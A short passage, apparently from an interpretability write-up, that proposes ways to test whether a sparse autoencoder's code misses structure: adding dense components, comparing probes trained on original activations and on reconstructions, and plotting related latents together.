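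A researcher could check for missing variation by adding a small dense part to the sparse code, or by using blocks of directions like those of Fel and colleagues. If either change lowers the number of bits at the same error, the original code was missing structure of that kind. Structure that matters for only a few tokens might have little effect on the total number of bits, so the researcher should also test the concept directly, by training one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. If the second probe does clearly worse, the sparse code has lost information about the concept. A feature like the circle of days may be reconstructed perfectly, so the researcher would also need to plot related latents together and change them as a group.
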